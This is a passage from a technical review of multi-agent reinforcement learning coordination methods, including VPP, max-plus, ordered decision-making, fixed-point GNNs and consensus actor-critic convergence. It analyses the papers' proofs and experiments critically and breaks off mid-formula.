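The policy networks of VPP and DGN are similar, since both run two rounds of attention between neighbours. They differ more in what the agents learn to estimate. Suppose two agents must go through different doors. DGN gives agent 1 one value for left and one for right, each averaged over what agent 2 tends to do. VPP's estimate $Q_1$ can give left a value of 1 if agent 2 goes right and 0 if agent 2 goes left. VPP's loss also adds up all the agents' estimates, so an agent learns from the effect of its action on its neighbours' returns as well as its own.

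VPP also improves on NeurComm's fingerprints, which stay the same through every round, by letting agents revise their intentions in each round before they act.

Qu and colleagues describe VPP as learning a joint policy, and the agents' choices can depend on each other under the target $\pi^*$. But the agents still draw their actions separately, as in the other GNN methods, so they can follow a convention but can't correlate their random choices as they could if they all saw the same coin flip.

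### Local rewards are not enough

Qu and colleagues criticise NeurComm for relying on the spatiotemporal Markov property, which they call a strong assumption. Their own proof seems to need something similar. The expected return splits into two parts,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i r_i(s, a_i, a_{\mathcal{N}_i}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big],$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation. The first part is a sum of neighbourhood terms by assumption. The second depends on how the joint action changes the situation, and the assumption about rewards puts no limit on that. When the proof moves back from one time step to the one before, it averages over futures that depend on every agent's action, but writes the result as if it depended only on a neighbourhood.

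The following counterexample is not from the paper. Four agents stand in a line, and each goes left or right. At the next time step, the state records whether agents 1 and 4 went different ways, and the team earns 1 if they did and 0 otherwise. Then the task ends. The reward depends only on the state, so it satisfies the assumption.

No neighbourhood in the line contains both agent 1 and agent 4. If we hold the actions of agents 2 and 3 fixed, any sum of neighbourhood terms therefore splits into a part that depends on agent 1 and a part that depends on agent 4:

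$$f(a_1, a_4) = g(a_1) + h(a_4).$$

Every function of this form satisfies

$$f(\text{left},\text{left}) + f(\text{right},\text{right}) = f(\text{left},\text{right}) + f(\text{right},\text{left}).$$

But the true values are 0 + 0 on one side and 1 + 1 on the other, so no choice of terms can represent them. Under the best joint policy with an entropy weight of 1, agents 1 and 4 differ 73% of the time, although each goes left half the time and agents 2 and 3 act at random. A random field with only neighbourhood terms would make agents 1 and 4 independent once the actions of agents 2 and 3 were known.

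The team could still earn the full reward here if agent 1 always went left and agent 4 always went right. So the counterexample refutes the formula for the best joint policy, but doesn't show that VPP must perform badly. Learning may be harder, though, because VPP's estimate for agent 1 takes only the actions of agents 1 and 2 as inputs. If agent 4 goes left half the time, both of agent 1's actions look equally good.

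The environment's transitions therefore need some locality too. Suppose each agent's reward depends on its own local state, which depends only on states and actions in its neighbourhood one step earlier. The next reward then depends on actions up to one hop away, the reward after that on actions up to two hops away, and so on. If the agents react to each other's messages, even more distant actions can matter. The formula is therefore exact for the next step and approximate for later ones. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Qu and colleagues used, discounting alone doesn't make the approximation good, so the influence of distant actions has to fade in the environment itself. That is plausible for traffic lights on a large map. If the task has only one time step, the formula holds as stated.

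### Do two rounds reach a fixed point?

Qu and colleagues conclude that their messages "converge approximately to the fixed point" of the mean-field rule or of whichever rule the designer unrolls. In the appendix, they argue that the learned update should be close to the true one with enough data, but concede that they can't bound the error. Even the exact mean-field rule can have several fixed points, and it can oscillate forever if all agents update at once, as they do in VPP's layers.

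A network whose rounds are contractions would avoid this problem. As Solodova, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *Graph Neural Networks Gone Hogwild*, a round $F$ is a contraction if there is a factor $\rho < 1$ such that

$$\|F(m) - F(m')\| \le \rho\,\|m - m'\|$$

for any two sets of messages $m$ and $m'$. Each round then shrinks the distance between them, so the messages approach the same fixed point from every start. After $k$ rounds, the remaining error is at most $\rho^k$ times the initial one.

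| Contraction factor | Error left after 2 rounds, at most | After 3 rounds, at most | Rounds that guarantee an error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 51% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 73% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 97% | 459 |

Even with a contraction factor of 0.5, two rounds can leave a quarter of the initial error. VPP doesn't guarantee any such factor, because its layers use softmax attention, which isn't automatically a contraction.

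A small factor makes the messages settle quickly, but information from distant agents fades at the same rate. Suppose the messages have settled and the observation of an agent $d$ hops away then changes. Agent $i$'s message stays the same for the next $d$ rounds, because the change hasn't reached it yet. But those $d$ rounds have already shrunk the distance to the new fixed point to at most $\rho^d$ of what it was. If we measure distance by the largest change at any agent, agent $i$'s message can therefore move by at most $\rho^d$ times that change. For an agent eight hops away, this limit is 0.4% of the largest change with a factor of 0.5, and 43% with a factor of 0.9. *MGNNI* (Liu, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) likewise links the limited range of GNNs that run to a fixed point to how their iterations converge.

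A contraction also erases the messages' starting values. If the agents' observations entered only at the start, the fixed point would be the same whatever they observed. *Asynchronous Message Passing for Addressing Oversquashing in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives a related result for ordinary layered GNNs, where the bound on one node's influence on another shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. VPP avoids the problem by feeding in the state every round. Random numbers that identical agents use to break ties must also enter every round, or the agents will end up with identical messages again.

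VPP may still perform well without a fixed point, because training scores only the actions that agents take after two rounds.

### What the experiments show

Qu and colleagues tested the mean-field version of VPP on traffic lights, on simulated particles moving on a plane, and on a grid where agents gather food and can attack each other. In the traffic task, the reward is the negative of the average travel time. They compared VPP with seven other methods, including DGN and NeurComm, and trained each method five times. The strongest competitor on several large tasks was PIC, whose agents receive the global state.

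| Task | VPP | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 junctions | −465 ± 20 | DGN: −1,210 ± 419 |
| 1,225 junctions | about −569 | PIC: about −4,660 |
| 200 agents moving to landmarks | −329,229 ± 14,730 | PIC: −425,085 ± 31,259 |

VPP's advantage over DGN at 100 junctions is unlikely to be luck, even though DGN's results varied a lot. All the methods performed about equally well on small traffic maps, so VPP's advantage is mainly on large ones. At 1,225 junctions, PIC's travel time was eight times as long, which suggests that it had barely learned to control them by the end of training. Most runs lasted 1 to 1.5 million steps, and Qu and colleagues note that even VPP's performance had not always levelled off by then.

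We can't tell from these comparisons why VPP did better. It differs from DGN in its loss, its estimates of neighbours' actions and its entropy bonus, as well as in how its messages are interpreted. To isolate the effect of the unrolled rule, we would have to train another network of similar size with the same loss.

A smaller experiment comes closer to doing this. Qu and colleagues used the task in which nine agents on a grid should all choose the same action, and replaced VPP's policy network with one that sends no messages. Without messages, the agents learned to act at random, while VPP found the optimal policy. They attribute this to independent agents not knowing what their allies will do. But the agents always observe the same constant, so after training, both networks output the same nine probabilities every time. A network without messages could therefore have learned to always choose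 "right". In this experiment, messages made a good convention easier to learn, but the agents didn't need them to follow it.

Qu and colleagues also tested rewards that are not local. They had 30 agents move to landmarks, but changed the reward to depend mostly on the distances between agents, with distant agents counting most. VPP earned 4,115 ± 21 with one round, 4,564 ± 22 with two and 4,586 ± 25 with three. The second round added 11%, and the third added less than 1%, about as much as the spread between runs.

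This could mean that the messages had nearly settled after two rounds, or that a third round added little new information. Each extra round brings in information from one hop farther away, which is how Qu and colleagues explain the gain. If each agent has eight neighbours, the setting that worked best in the ordinary version of this task, two hops may already cover most of a team of 30. The ordinary version also showed a large gain from the second round and a small one from the third. The test didn't compare VPP with a method that doesn't assume local rewards, so we can't tell how much VPP lost when the assumption failed.

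Qu and colleagues don't report how far the messages were from a fixed point, or how close the action probabilities came to the true mean-field answer. They could have measured that closeness on the nine-agent grid, where the exact answer is easy to compute. They also didn't run the version based on sum-product, so the claim that unrolling a different rule can lead to a different known answer remains untested.

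### Building in a guarantee

An implicit GNN takes the opposite approach to unrolling. Its output is, by definition, the fixed point of a single round, and the designer restricts the network so that the fixed point exists and the messages reach it. *Implicit Graph Neural Networks* (2020) does this for rounds of the form

$$x^{(k+1)} = \varphi\big(Mx^{(k)} + v\big),$$

where $x$ lists all the agents' messages, $M$ combines the learned weights with the graph, $v$ contains the observations, and $\varphi$ is a function such as tanh that never increases differences. If the spectral radius of $|M|$, the matrix of absolute values, is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point and the messages reach it.

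The mean-field rule that led the nine agents to agree has this form but fails the condition, so a network that meets the condition can't reproduce the rule. Such a network can still learn a convention by putting a preference for going right into $v$.

The original GNN by Scarselli and colleagues used a weaker safeguard, a training penalty on rounds that amplify small changes. Solodova and colleagues point out that the penalty applies only at the fixed point, so messages that start far from that point may never reach it.

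The energy GNN is a more flexible design. A neural network defines an energy as a sum of local terms, with restrictions on its weights that make the energy strongly convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Agents use gradients from their neighbours to adjust their vectors and lower the energy, and if the steps are small enough, they provably reach the lowest point. In one test, 100 nodes in a line all had to report a label that only the first node received. The energy GNN with attention made errors in 0.25% of cases, compared with 26.9% for the implicit GNN from 2020 and 47% for two common GNNs with a fixed number of layers. A network that is guaranteed to settle can therefore carry information over long distances, though it may need many rounds.

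These results have not carried over well to a later comparison. *Fixed Points Without Fixed Diffusion* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) tested the energy GNN on several of the same tasks. When nodes had to count how many there were, its median error was about twice that of a network that sent no messages. When they had to work out their relative positions, its solver did not converge in any of the five training runs. A proof of convergence for small enough steps doesn't ensure that a practical solver will converge.

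Bourgerie and colleagues' own network, SheafDEQ, gets its guarantee without limiting the size of the learned weights. In each round, it applies tanh to the combined messages and adds a constant $\beta$ of at least 1.2, so every entry stays positive. Errors are measured as ratios, which the added constant keeps small. The guaranteed contraction factor is 0.99 with $\beta = 1.2$ and 0.499 with $\beta = 1.603$. According to the table above, this difference reduces the number of rounds needed to guarantee a 1% error from about 460 to seven, although the messages may settle faster in practice.

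To test how much the guarantee matters, Bourgerie and colleagues removed from SheafDEQ a normalisation step that the guarantee depends on. This made no consistent difference to accuracy at the number of rounds used in training. When they continued to 100 rounds, the messages in this version kept changing more than SheafDEQ's, but both networks stayed accurate. A third network, which repeats an attention block and has no guarantee, lost accuracy when it ran well beyond its 20 training rounds, much as the distance estimates of Weil and colleagues' routers did. But at 20 rounds it beat SheafDEQ on two of the four distributed tasks, including one where nodes that each observe one pixel must identify a handwritten digit (95.7% correct against 89.9%). Agents that always act after the same number of rounds may therefore gain little from a guarantee of convergence.

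In all these tests, nodes predict something that has a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, agents' actions affect what they observe next, and several joint actions can be equally good.

### Fixed points in recent reinforcement learning

Networks that output a fixed point, often called deep equilibrium models, have become faster and more reliable. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) guarantees convergence by limiting how much each round can amplify differences. This also makes computation up to 4.75 times faster, with a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

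Some ways of finding a fixed point don't suit agents that can only talk to their neighbours. *DEFlow* (2026) uses an equilibrium layer in a single agent's policy, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps. It solves for all the steps together using Anderson acceleration, a method that mixes earlier guesses to reach the answer sooner. In a team, the agents would have to add up their errors across the whole graph to compute the right mixture. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for graph networks. One existing solver works with a wider range of weights but rules out decentralised computation, while a stricter condition on the weights lets each node compute its own part. The stricter condition applies only to graphs whose links run both ways, and extending it to one-way links is still an open problem.

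Team size can also be an obstacle. *DICE* (2026), which studies coordination between language models, notes that a general condition for a unique equilibrium depends on the number of agents and can be stricter than necessary for large teams. It proposes a hierarchy in which a global controller chooses a broad intention and local parts fill in the details. In a text-based game, the hierarchy reduced the final gap to the optimum from 0.07 to 0.01.

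Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, bring the idea of a fixed point into cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their method, CMAT, has a central network that observes everything and produces a "consensus" vector $c$, which all agents use when they choose their actions. Ideally, the vector should agree with the actions it leads to:

$$c^* = \Phi\big(o,\, \hat{a}_1(c^*), \ldots, \hat{a}_n(c^*)\big),$$

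where $\hat{a}_i(c)$ is agent $i$'s best action given $c$, and $\Phi$ summarises the actions and observations in a new vector. CMAT revises its vector for as many rounds as there are agents. It did better than competing methods in most of the tests, which included simulated combat, robot control and football.

Zhao and colleagues model each round as a step uphill on some measure of coordination, and show that the measure would then never fall. They don't assume that attention is a contraction. They describe the uphill steps as a way of interpreting the network, and don't claim that training produces them.

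The network they built also differs from this picture. It receives the round number as an input, so each round can apply a different function, and a vector that one round leaves unchanged may change in the next. The agents then act on a learned mixture of the vectors from all rounds, not just the last one. When Zhao and colleagues used only the last vector, performance fell in most tasks. They also found that doubling the number of rounds could make training harder, which they attribute to noise and redundant information.

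## Does it help to let agents decide in order, or on a graph without cycles?

Messages can keep changing without settling because each agent reacts to neighbours that are reacting to it. A designer can prevent this by having the agents decide in order, so that each one reacts only to choices that are already fixed. For max-plus, removing the cycles from the coordination graph also prevents it.

### One coin for two agents

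Take the two agents who earn 1 for going through the same door. Agent 1 tosses a coin, picks a door accordingly and tells agent 2, which follows. One message is enough, and the joint policy is

$$\pi(a_1, a_2) = \pi_1(a_1)\,\pi_2(a_2 \mid a_1).$$

A joint policy can give "both left" and "both right" a probability of one half each, but agents that draw their actions independently can't do this. If agents 1 and 2 go left with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the chance that agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right is $p(1-q)$. This would have to be 0, because the two matching outcomes already have a total probability of 1. So either $p = 0$ and they never both go left, or $q = 1$ and they never both go right.

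Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to larger teams. They draw an arrow from one agent to another if the second learns the first one's choice before making its own. The arrows may not form a cycle. If $\mathcal{P}_i$ stands for agent $i$'s parents, the agents whose arrows point to it, the joint policy is

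$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_{\mathcal{P}_i}).$$

Statisticians call this structure a Bayesian network. The agents choose independently if there are no arrows, while the formula can represent any joint policy if there is an arrow between every pair. For the 25 traffic lights, that takes 300 arrows, and a table for the last light would need an entry for each of about $6 \times 10^{16}$ combinations of earlier settings in each situation. Such a table is impractical, so large teams need neural networks, fewer arrows or both.

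### What order does for training

A team doesn't need correlated choices to get the maximum return. As Chen and Zhang point out, some optimal joint policy is always deterministic, so agents can follow it independently once they find it, but finding it is difficult.

Deciding in order can help the two hunters with the dangerous animal. A joint attack earns 10 and a lone attack loses 5. If the second hunter sees the first one attack, it can join for 10 or hold back for −5, so it has a clear reason to learn to join. Once it joins more than a third of the time, attacking is the better choice for the first hunter too. But the first hunter may give up attacking before the second has learned this, and then the second gets no more chances to learn.

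Chen and Zhang's main theorem does not rule out this failure. It covers cooperative games in which each agent keeps a table with a separate score for every combination of situation, parents' actions and own action, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. All agents observe the full situation and follow the exact gradient of the team's return in small steps. Rewards are bounded, and every situation keeps occurring. If the policies converge under these conditions, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, whichever acyclic graph the designer chose. The proof treats the parents' actions as part of the situation, which reduces the problem to one already solved for independent agents. The theorem assumes convergence and does not prove it.

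Letting agents decide in order doesn't rule out the poor equilibrium in which both use the right-hand door, for a reward of 1, instead of the left-hand door, for a reward of 2. If agent 2 goes right whatever agent 1 does, agent 1 has no reason to go left. Agent 2 would be wrong to go right after agent 1 went left, but agent 1 never goes left, so this mistake never lowers the reward and training doesn't correct it.

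Chen and Zhang prove that the joint policy that training converges to is optimal if an arrow connects every pair of agents and every combination of parents' actions keeps occurring. Their experiment shows that the second condition is hard to meet. Two, three or five agents each choose between two states, with a 10% chance of ending up in the wrong one, and the team's reward is higher when more of them are in the same state. Across 50 random starts, training brought the agents close to a Nash equilibrium with every graph. The graph with all the arrows gave the best results, but agents learned most slowly with it and still fell short of the optimum because they had stopped making some choices. A simple chain did about as well with five agents but poorly with three.

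*Convergence Rates of Bayesian Network Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, proposes a penalty that keeps any action from dying out. The penalty is added to the training goal and grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. With it, they bound the number of training steps the team needs to come close to an equilibrium on any acyclic graph, or close to the optimum if an arrow joins every pair of agents. The second bound includes the square of the number of joint actions, which is about $9 \times 10^{34}$ for the 25 traffic lights, and a factor that doubles with each additional agent.

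The proof for the optimum seems incomplete. It requires every earlier choice to remain fairly likely, but it derives this only for actions that are at least as good as the agent's average. If the same inequality held for all actions, an agent with two actions would take the worse one at least a quarter of the time, which a nearly optimal team would not do. The conclusion can probably be proved another way. Where the gradient is exactly zero, one can add up in order how much each agent's choice gains over its average. Most of the terms cancel, and the remaining gap to the optimum is proportional to the weight of the penalty, without the factor that doubles. Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, so they don't show how well the penalty works in practice.

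### Learning the arrows, then removing them

For harder tasks, Chen and Zhang train a neural network to redraw the arrows at each time step. In one test, ten islands send messages by radio. The team earns 0.1 for each message that gets through and loses 10 if neighbouring islands send at the same time. Teams with learned arrows did about as well as teams with all the arrows, and both beat independent agents. In one example, island 7 knew that its neighbours 2 and 8 were staying silent, so it sent its message. With independent agents, islands 2 and 7 both held back to be safe. But in this task the arrows also carried the parents' observations, so the order of decisions may account for only part of the gain.

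In two simulated StarCraft battles, the arrows carried only actions. With no pressure to drop arrows, the network kept almost all of them in one battle and about 70% in the other. Chen and Zhang then made it drop arrows gradually until none were left. The resulting agents acted independently but did better than agents trained independently from the start. A team can therefore use an order to find good policies during training and then act without waiting for anyone. In one of the battles, however, performance fell almost to the level of the independently trained agents as arrows were removed, before recovering.

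### Who should go first?

The best-known method in which agents decide in order is the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2022. It generates the team's actions one at a time, as a language model generates words, and each action depends on the earlier ones and on all the agents' observations. A large enough network can therefore represent any joint policy in any order, so the order can affect only how easily training finds a good one.

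Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PMAT*, argue that the order in which agents decide matters a lot. Their example is a football attack in which one player has the ball and a teammate has a clear shot. If the teammate decides first and chooses to shoot, the player with the ball knows that a pass is worthwhile. Ten agents have about 3.6 million possible orders, so PMAT doesn't compare them all. Instead, a small network scores each agent, and a higher score gives the agent a larger weight. PMAT draws the first agent with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the second from those left in the same way, and so on. If three agents have weights 2, 1 and 1, the agent with weight 2 goes first half the time. Training raises the probability of orders that led to better results than expected. After training, the agents decide in order of their scores, highest first.

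| Task | PMAT | MAT | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 10 against 11 identical units | 99.4% | 97.5% | 75.0% | 93.1% |
| StarCraft, mixed units | 85.0% | 75.0% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| Football counterattack, average score | 0.899 | 0.780 | 0.588 | 0.533 |

The StarCraft figures are win rates. MAPPO and HAPPO agents choose their actions at the same time. Learning the order helped most where the agents had different roles. A version of MAT with a random order did worse than PMAT, and its results varied widely in some tasks.

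*AOAD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2025) instead has the network predict, after each decision, which agent should go next. In its tests, MAT reached a 100% win rate in the same mixed battle, so the ten points that PMAT gained there may reflect faster learning more than a better final policy. The learned order showed its clearest gain on a simulated running robot with six joints, each controlled by one agent, where it scored 13,686 compared with 11,970 for MAT. But MAT with better-tuned settings scored 12,778, and the remaining difference is smaller than the spread between the five training runs. Among fixed orders, going from the rear foot to the front worked better than the reverse. The designer still has to choose the first agent, and in battles between identical units, starting with a unit in the middle of the group could give steadier results.

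### Waiting for a turn

In a chain of 25 traffic lights, the last light can't decide until the other 24 have. The waiting time depends on the longest path through the graph, so a different graph can shorten it. If every light on the five-by-five grid informs only its neighbours to the east and south, the lights on each diagonal can decide at the same time, and the whole grid finishes in nine steps.

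With fewer arrows, an agent may not learn of a choice it needs to know. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a sparse set of arrows can still guarantee the best joint policy if it stands in a specific relation to the coordination graph. Suppose three lights in a row face a single decision with known payoffs, and only neighbours share payoffs. Light 3 needs to know what light 2 chose, but light 1's choice then makes no further difference to it. On the grid, if the lights decide row by row, each one needs to know only the previous five choices, because the lights before those have no undecided neighbours. This takes 110 arrows instead of 300 but saves no time, because each light must still wait for the one before it. The diagonal scheme is much faster but lacks this guarantee.

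The agents must also agree on the order. If two agents both act as though they go first, they choose independently, and if each waits for the other, neither acts. Numbering the agents in advance settles this easily, but a learned order is harder to agree on. The networks of Chen and Zhang, Hu and colleagues, and Takayama and Fujita all use the whole team's observations to work out who follows whom. Agents that can communicate only with their neighbours would have to pass those observations across the graph before the first agent could act.

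### Groups that act at the same time

*Towards Efficient Collaboration via Graph Modeling in Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes MAT so that no agent has to wait for another. Its method, f-MAT, divides the agents into overlapping groups and adds a virtual node, called a factor, for each group. Each factor combines its members' vectors using attention, and then each agent combines its factors' vectors. Agents that belong to two groups carry information between them, so a few such layers can connect the whole team.

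In f-MAT, all agents update their intended actions in parallel, starting from a guess based on the observations. Fan and colleagues compare this to Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that repeatedly redraws each variable given the current values of the others. Standard Gibbs sampling redraws one variable at a time, whereas f-MAT updates all agents at once, for a small fixed number of layers. Each agent's final action probabilities depend only on observations, so f-MAT loses the correlated choices that deciding in order provides. It also goes back to a fixed number of message rounds.

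This worked well in practice. In a simplified traffic task, agents on a square grid set gates to horizontal or vertical, and traffic moves along a row or column only if all the gates in it line up. Two methods with less communication, MAPPO and a more decentralised version of MAT, earned about 75% of f-MAT's reward with 100 agents and 65% with 144. On the map of 28 traffic lights in Monaco that Chu and colleagues used, f-MAT did about as well as MAT, and it matched the two weaker methods' results in three fifths of their training time. The groups were hardly local, however. In one version, Fan and colleagues split the 28 lights at random into two groups and added each light's neighbours, which gave groups of about 20.

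In tests of voltage control in small power grids, MAT did best with six generators but worst of the four methods with 20, while f-MAT was among the best in both cases. Fan and colleagues suggest that information about distant generators hurt MAT's performance. MAT can represent every joint policy that f-MAT can, so its poor result with 20 generators must come from training. MAT was also the slowest to choose actions, because it produces them one by one, while f-MAT took about as long as MAPPO. Adding layers to f-MAT helped up to about three, with little benefit beyond that.

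### How often does max-plus miss the best joint action?

Agents that use max-plus don't have to wait for turns, but cycles in the coordination graph can lead them to the wrong joint action. In *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens. They connected every pair of agents, gave each agent three actions, drew each payoff at random from −1, 0 and 1, and added some noise. They ran max-plus for 100 rounds, ten times as many as earlier methods usually allowed, and compared its answer with the best joint action, found by checking every possibility (about 387 million for 18 agents).

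As Yang and colleagues raised the number of agents from 2 to 18, max-plus found the best joint action less often, and its errors grew. Their plots run from 50 to 100% for the share of correct answers, and from 0 to 20% for the relative error that only the worst tenth of cases exceed, so max-plus usually came close to the best payoff even when it missed the best joint action. However, these payoffs were random, and payoffs that a network has learned for a real task may be easier or harder for max-plus to handle.

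No message rule is likely to remove the problem entirely. Yang and colleagues prove that on fully connected graphs, even guaranteeing a certain fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. On a tree, the agents can easily find the best joint action. They pass values towards one agent, the root, which chooses first. The choices then pass outwards, and each agent picks the best reply to its neighbour nearer the root. Because the agents choose in order, ties between equally good joint actions don't lead them to pick mismatched actions.

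### A different tree for every situation

A tree that connects the 25 traffic lights keeps only 24 of the grid's 40 edges. Removing edges is sometimes harmless. In the triangle where max-plus oscillated forever, removing any one edge leaves a chain on which the messages settle, and the resulting joint action is still optimal. In other cases the missing edge matters, and which edge matters can change from moment to moment.

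The method of Yang and colleagues, SOP-CG, therefore picks a new graph in each situation. It learns payoffs for all pairs of agents, as DCG does, and treats the choice of graph as one more action in training:

$$G = \arg\max_{G' \in \mathcal{G}} \Big(\max_a Q(a; G')\Big).$$

The set $\mathcal{G}$ contains either all ways of pairing up the agents or all trees that connect them. An existing algorithm finds the best pairing exactly. Ten agents can be connected by 100 million different trees, so SOP-CG builds its tree greedily, repeatedly adding the edge that most raises the achievable value until every agent is connected. It may miss the best tree, but it always finds the best joint action on the tree it builds.

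Picking the graph with the highest estimated value also favours graphs whose values the network overestimates. SOP-CG counters this by training the highest estimate across all graphs towards the observed result, even if the agents used a different graph at the time. Without this correction, learning sometimes collapsed. Yang and colleagues have no strong guarantee that the choice of graph or the values will converge.

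In a test game, agents belong to groups of three. In one of the groups, every member can take a special action. Each agent that takes it lowers the team's reward by 0.5, but the team receives 2.5 if all three do, for a net gain of 1. SOP-CG with trees reached the best possible return with 6 to 21 agents. DCG, which connected every pair of agents, did badly with 15 or more, as max-plus missed the best joint action increasingly often. With 21 agents, a tree can have at most 14 edges within groups, and SOP-CG used all 14 by the end of training.

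SOP-CG beat its competitors on three of six standard coordination tasks. On one of these, in which 15 sensors track targets, it earned more than twice the reward of the best competitor. Trees did better than pairs when up to ten agents had to surround a faster opponent, but worse when two agents were enough to catch their prey. A fixed chain also did well on the sensor task, where the numbering puts neighbouring sensors next to each other, but failed on other tasks.

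On the radio islands task, Yang and colleagues gave DCG the true graph, which has cycles, and it peaked at about the same level as SOP-CG. When they replaced max-plus with an exhaustive search on that graph, the team did better than SOP-CG. The edges that a tree leaves out therefore had some value here, but the agents couldn't benefit from them with max-plus.

In *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) keep only the edges on which one agent's action changes the payoff most, measured by the payoff's variance. This typically halves communication. They prove a bound under which removing an edge is less likely to change the two agents' actions when this variance is small. But a large variance doesn't show that two agents need to coordinate, since a payoff that depends only on agent 2's action can still vary a lot. The remaining graph may also contain cycles,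 so max-plus can fail.

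## Does training itself converge, and to what?

Removing cycles from a coordination graph makes max-plus converge within each decision. This doesn't guarantee that training converges, because the networks that produce the payoffs and messages keep changing over thousands of episodes. It is harder to tell whether the networks will converge if the agents also learn what to send, because each agent has to interpret messages whose meaning is still changing.

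### When the sender changes its code

An agent's environment changes as its neighbours learn, as when the upstream light gradually turned green more often. Learned messages add a second source of change, because the same message can come to mean something different.

Suppose one of two doors pays 1, each equally often. Agent 1 sees which door it is and sends agent 2 a 0 or a 1, and agent 2 picks a door. Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 sends a 1 when the left door pays, minus the probability that it does so when the right door pays. Let $y$ be the probability that agent 2 goes left after a 1, minus the probability that it goes left after a 0. The expected reward is then

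$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + xy).$$

If $x = y = 1$, the agents have a perfect code and always earn a reward of 1. The reversed code, $x = y = -1$, works equally well. But if agent 1 switches to the reversed code while agent 2 keeps the original, the reward falls to 0, even though agent 2's network has not changed.

Training can also stall at $x = y = 0$, where agent 1's messages carry no information and agent 2 ignores them. The reward is ½, and neither agent can raise it alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The gradient is also zero, since the reward's derivative is $y/2$ with respect to $x$ and $x/2$ with respect to $y$. The equilibrium is unstable because small values of $x$ and $y$ with the same sign reinforce each other until a code forms. This can take a long time if both start near zero.

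Training can converge even though the agents' codes change along the way. When agents share a reward and gradients flow through their messages, as in CommNet, all their weights form a single list $\theta$. The expected return $J(\theta)$ is then a fixed function, and the messages are inner layers of one large network. Small enough steps along the exact gradient never lower $J$. In practice, many methods estimate the gradient with a critic, which lags behind the changing policies and codes. The convergence proofs differ largely in how they control this lag.

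### Averaging critics with the neighbours

In consensus actor-critic, agents average their critics with their neighbours' critics during training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues proved in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) that this converges when every agent observes the whole network's state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. The agents are trained to raise the team's average reward, which none of them can observe.

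Each agent $i$ estimates the team's value as $\omega_i^\top \phi(s,a)$, a weighted sum of fixed features $\phi$ such as queue lengths. At every step it corrects its weights using its own reward, then averages them with its neighbours' weights:

$$\tilde\omega_i = \omega_i + \beta\,\delta_i\,\phi(s,a), \qquad \omega_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j c_{ij}\,\tilde\omega_j.$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size and $\delta_i$ is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the current prediction and the value implied by the latest reward and the next prediction. One choice for $c_{ij}$ is $1/(1+\max(d_i, d_j))$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours agent $i$ has. Suppose three lights in a row hold the values −6, 0 and 0 for the same weight. One exchange changes these to −4, −2 and 0, and a second to about −3.3, −2 and −0.7. With further exchanges, all three approach the average, −2, without any agent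 having to reveal its rewards.

Each agent then makes an action more likely if its critic rates it above the average of that agent's own options. The step sizes for these policy updates become negligible relative to the critic's, so the policies barely change while the critic learns. If the policies are fixed, every agent's critic converges to the same weights, the ones a single learner would find if it observed the average reward. The policies converge to points where the estimated gradient is zero. The linear critic usually has some error, so these points are at best near a local optimum, and only if the error is small.

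Some of the other conditions are mild. Rewards must be bounded, the policy must give every action a nonzero probability, and the communication network must be connected on average, though individual links may fail at random. Requiring a linear critic is much more restrictive. Zhang and colleagues point out that temporal-difference learning may fail to converge with a nonlinear one. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same limitation in several guarantees for networked agents. These guarantees also hold only as the number of training steps goes to infinity.

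Unlike NeurComm's agents, the agents here exchange critic weights in order to learn, and they don't need to communicate after training because each observes the whole state.

### Learning from a few hops

*Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lets agents act on the states within $\kappa$ hops and compares the result with the best joint policy, not just a local optimum. Agents alternate between two steps. They first follow their current policies for long enough to estimate their returns, using tables that cover states and actions in a somewhat larger neighbourhood. They then start again from uniform policies and repeatedly compute

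$$\pi_i(a_i) \propto \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_j \sim \pi_j}\big[Q_i(a_i, a_{\mathcal{N}_i^\kappa})\big]\Big),$$

where $Q_i$ averages the estimates from agent $i$'s neighbourhood. With the step size that the theorem prescribes, this is the mean-field rule with all agents updating at once. That rule made nine agents on a grid flip between left and right forever when the entropy weight $\tau$ was 1.

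After the agents have repeated the two steps $M$ times, the gap to the best joint policy is, with high probability, at most

$$\gamma^M D + \frac{C}{(\kappa/2 + 1)^\mu},$$

where $D$ is the largest initial gap in any situation and $C$ and $\mu$ are constants. The first term vanishes quickly as training continues. The second remains, because the agents ignore everything more than $\kappa$ hops away. It relies on the influence of distant agents fading, and shrinks only polynomially. The number of samples depends on the size of the neighbourhoods instead of the whole network, which is a large saving on a sparse graph.

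The theorem avoids the flipping by making the entropy weight enormous. It requires

$$\tau \ge 40\,e\,\bar r\,A^2\,\frac{4-3\gamma}{4-5\gamma},$$

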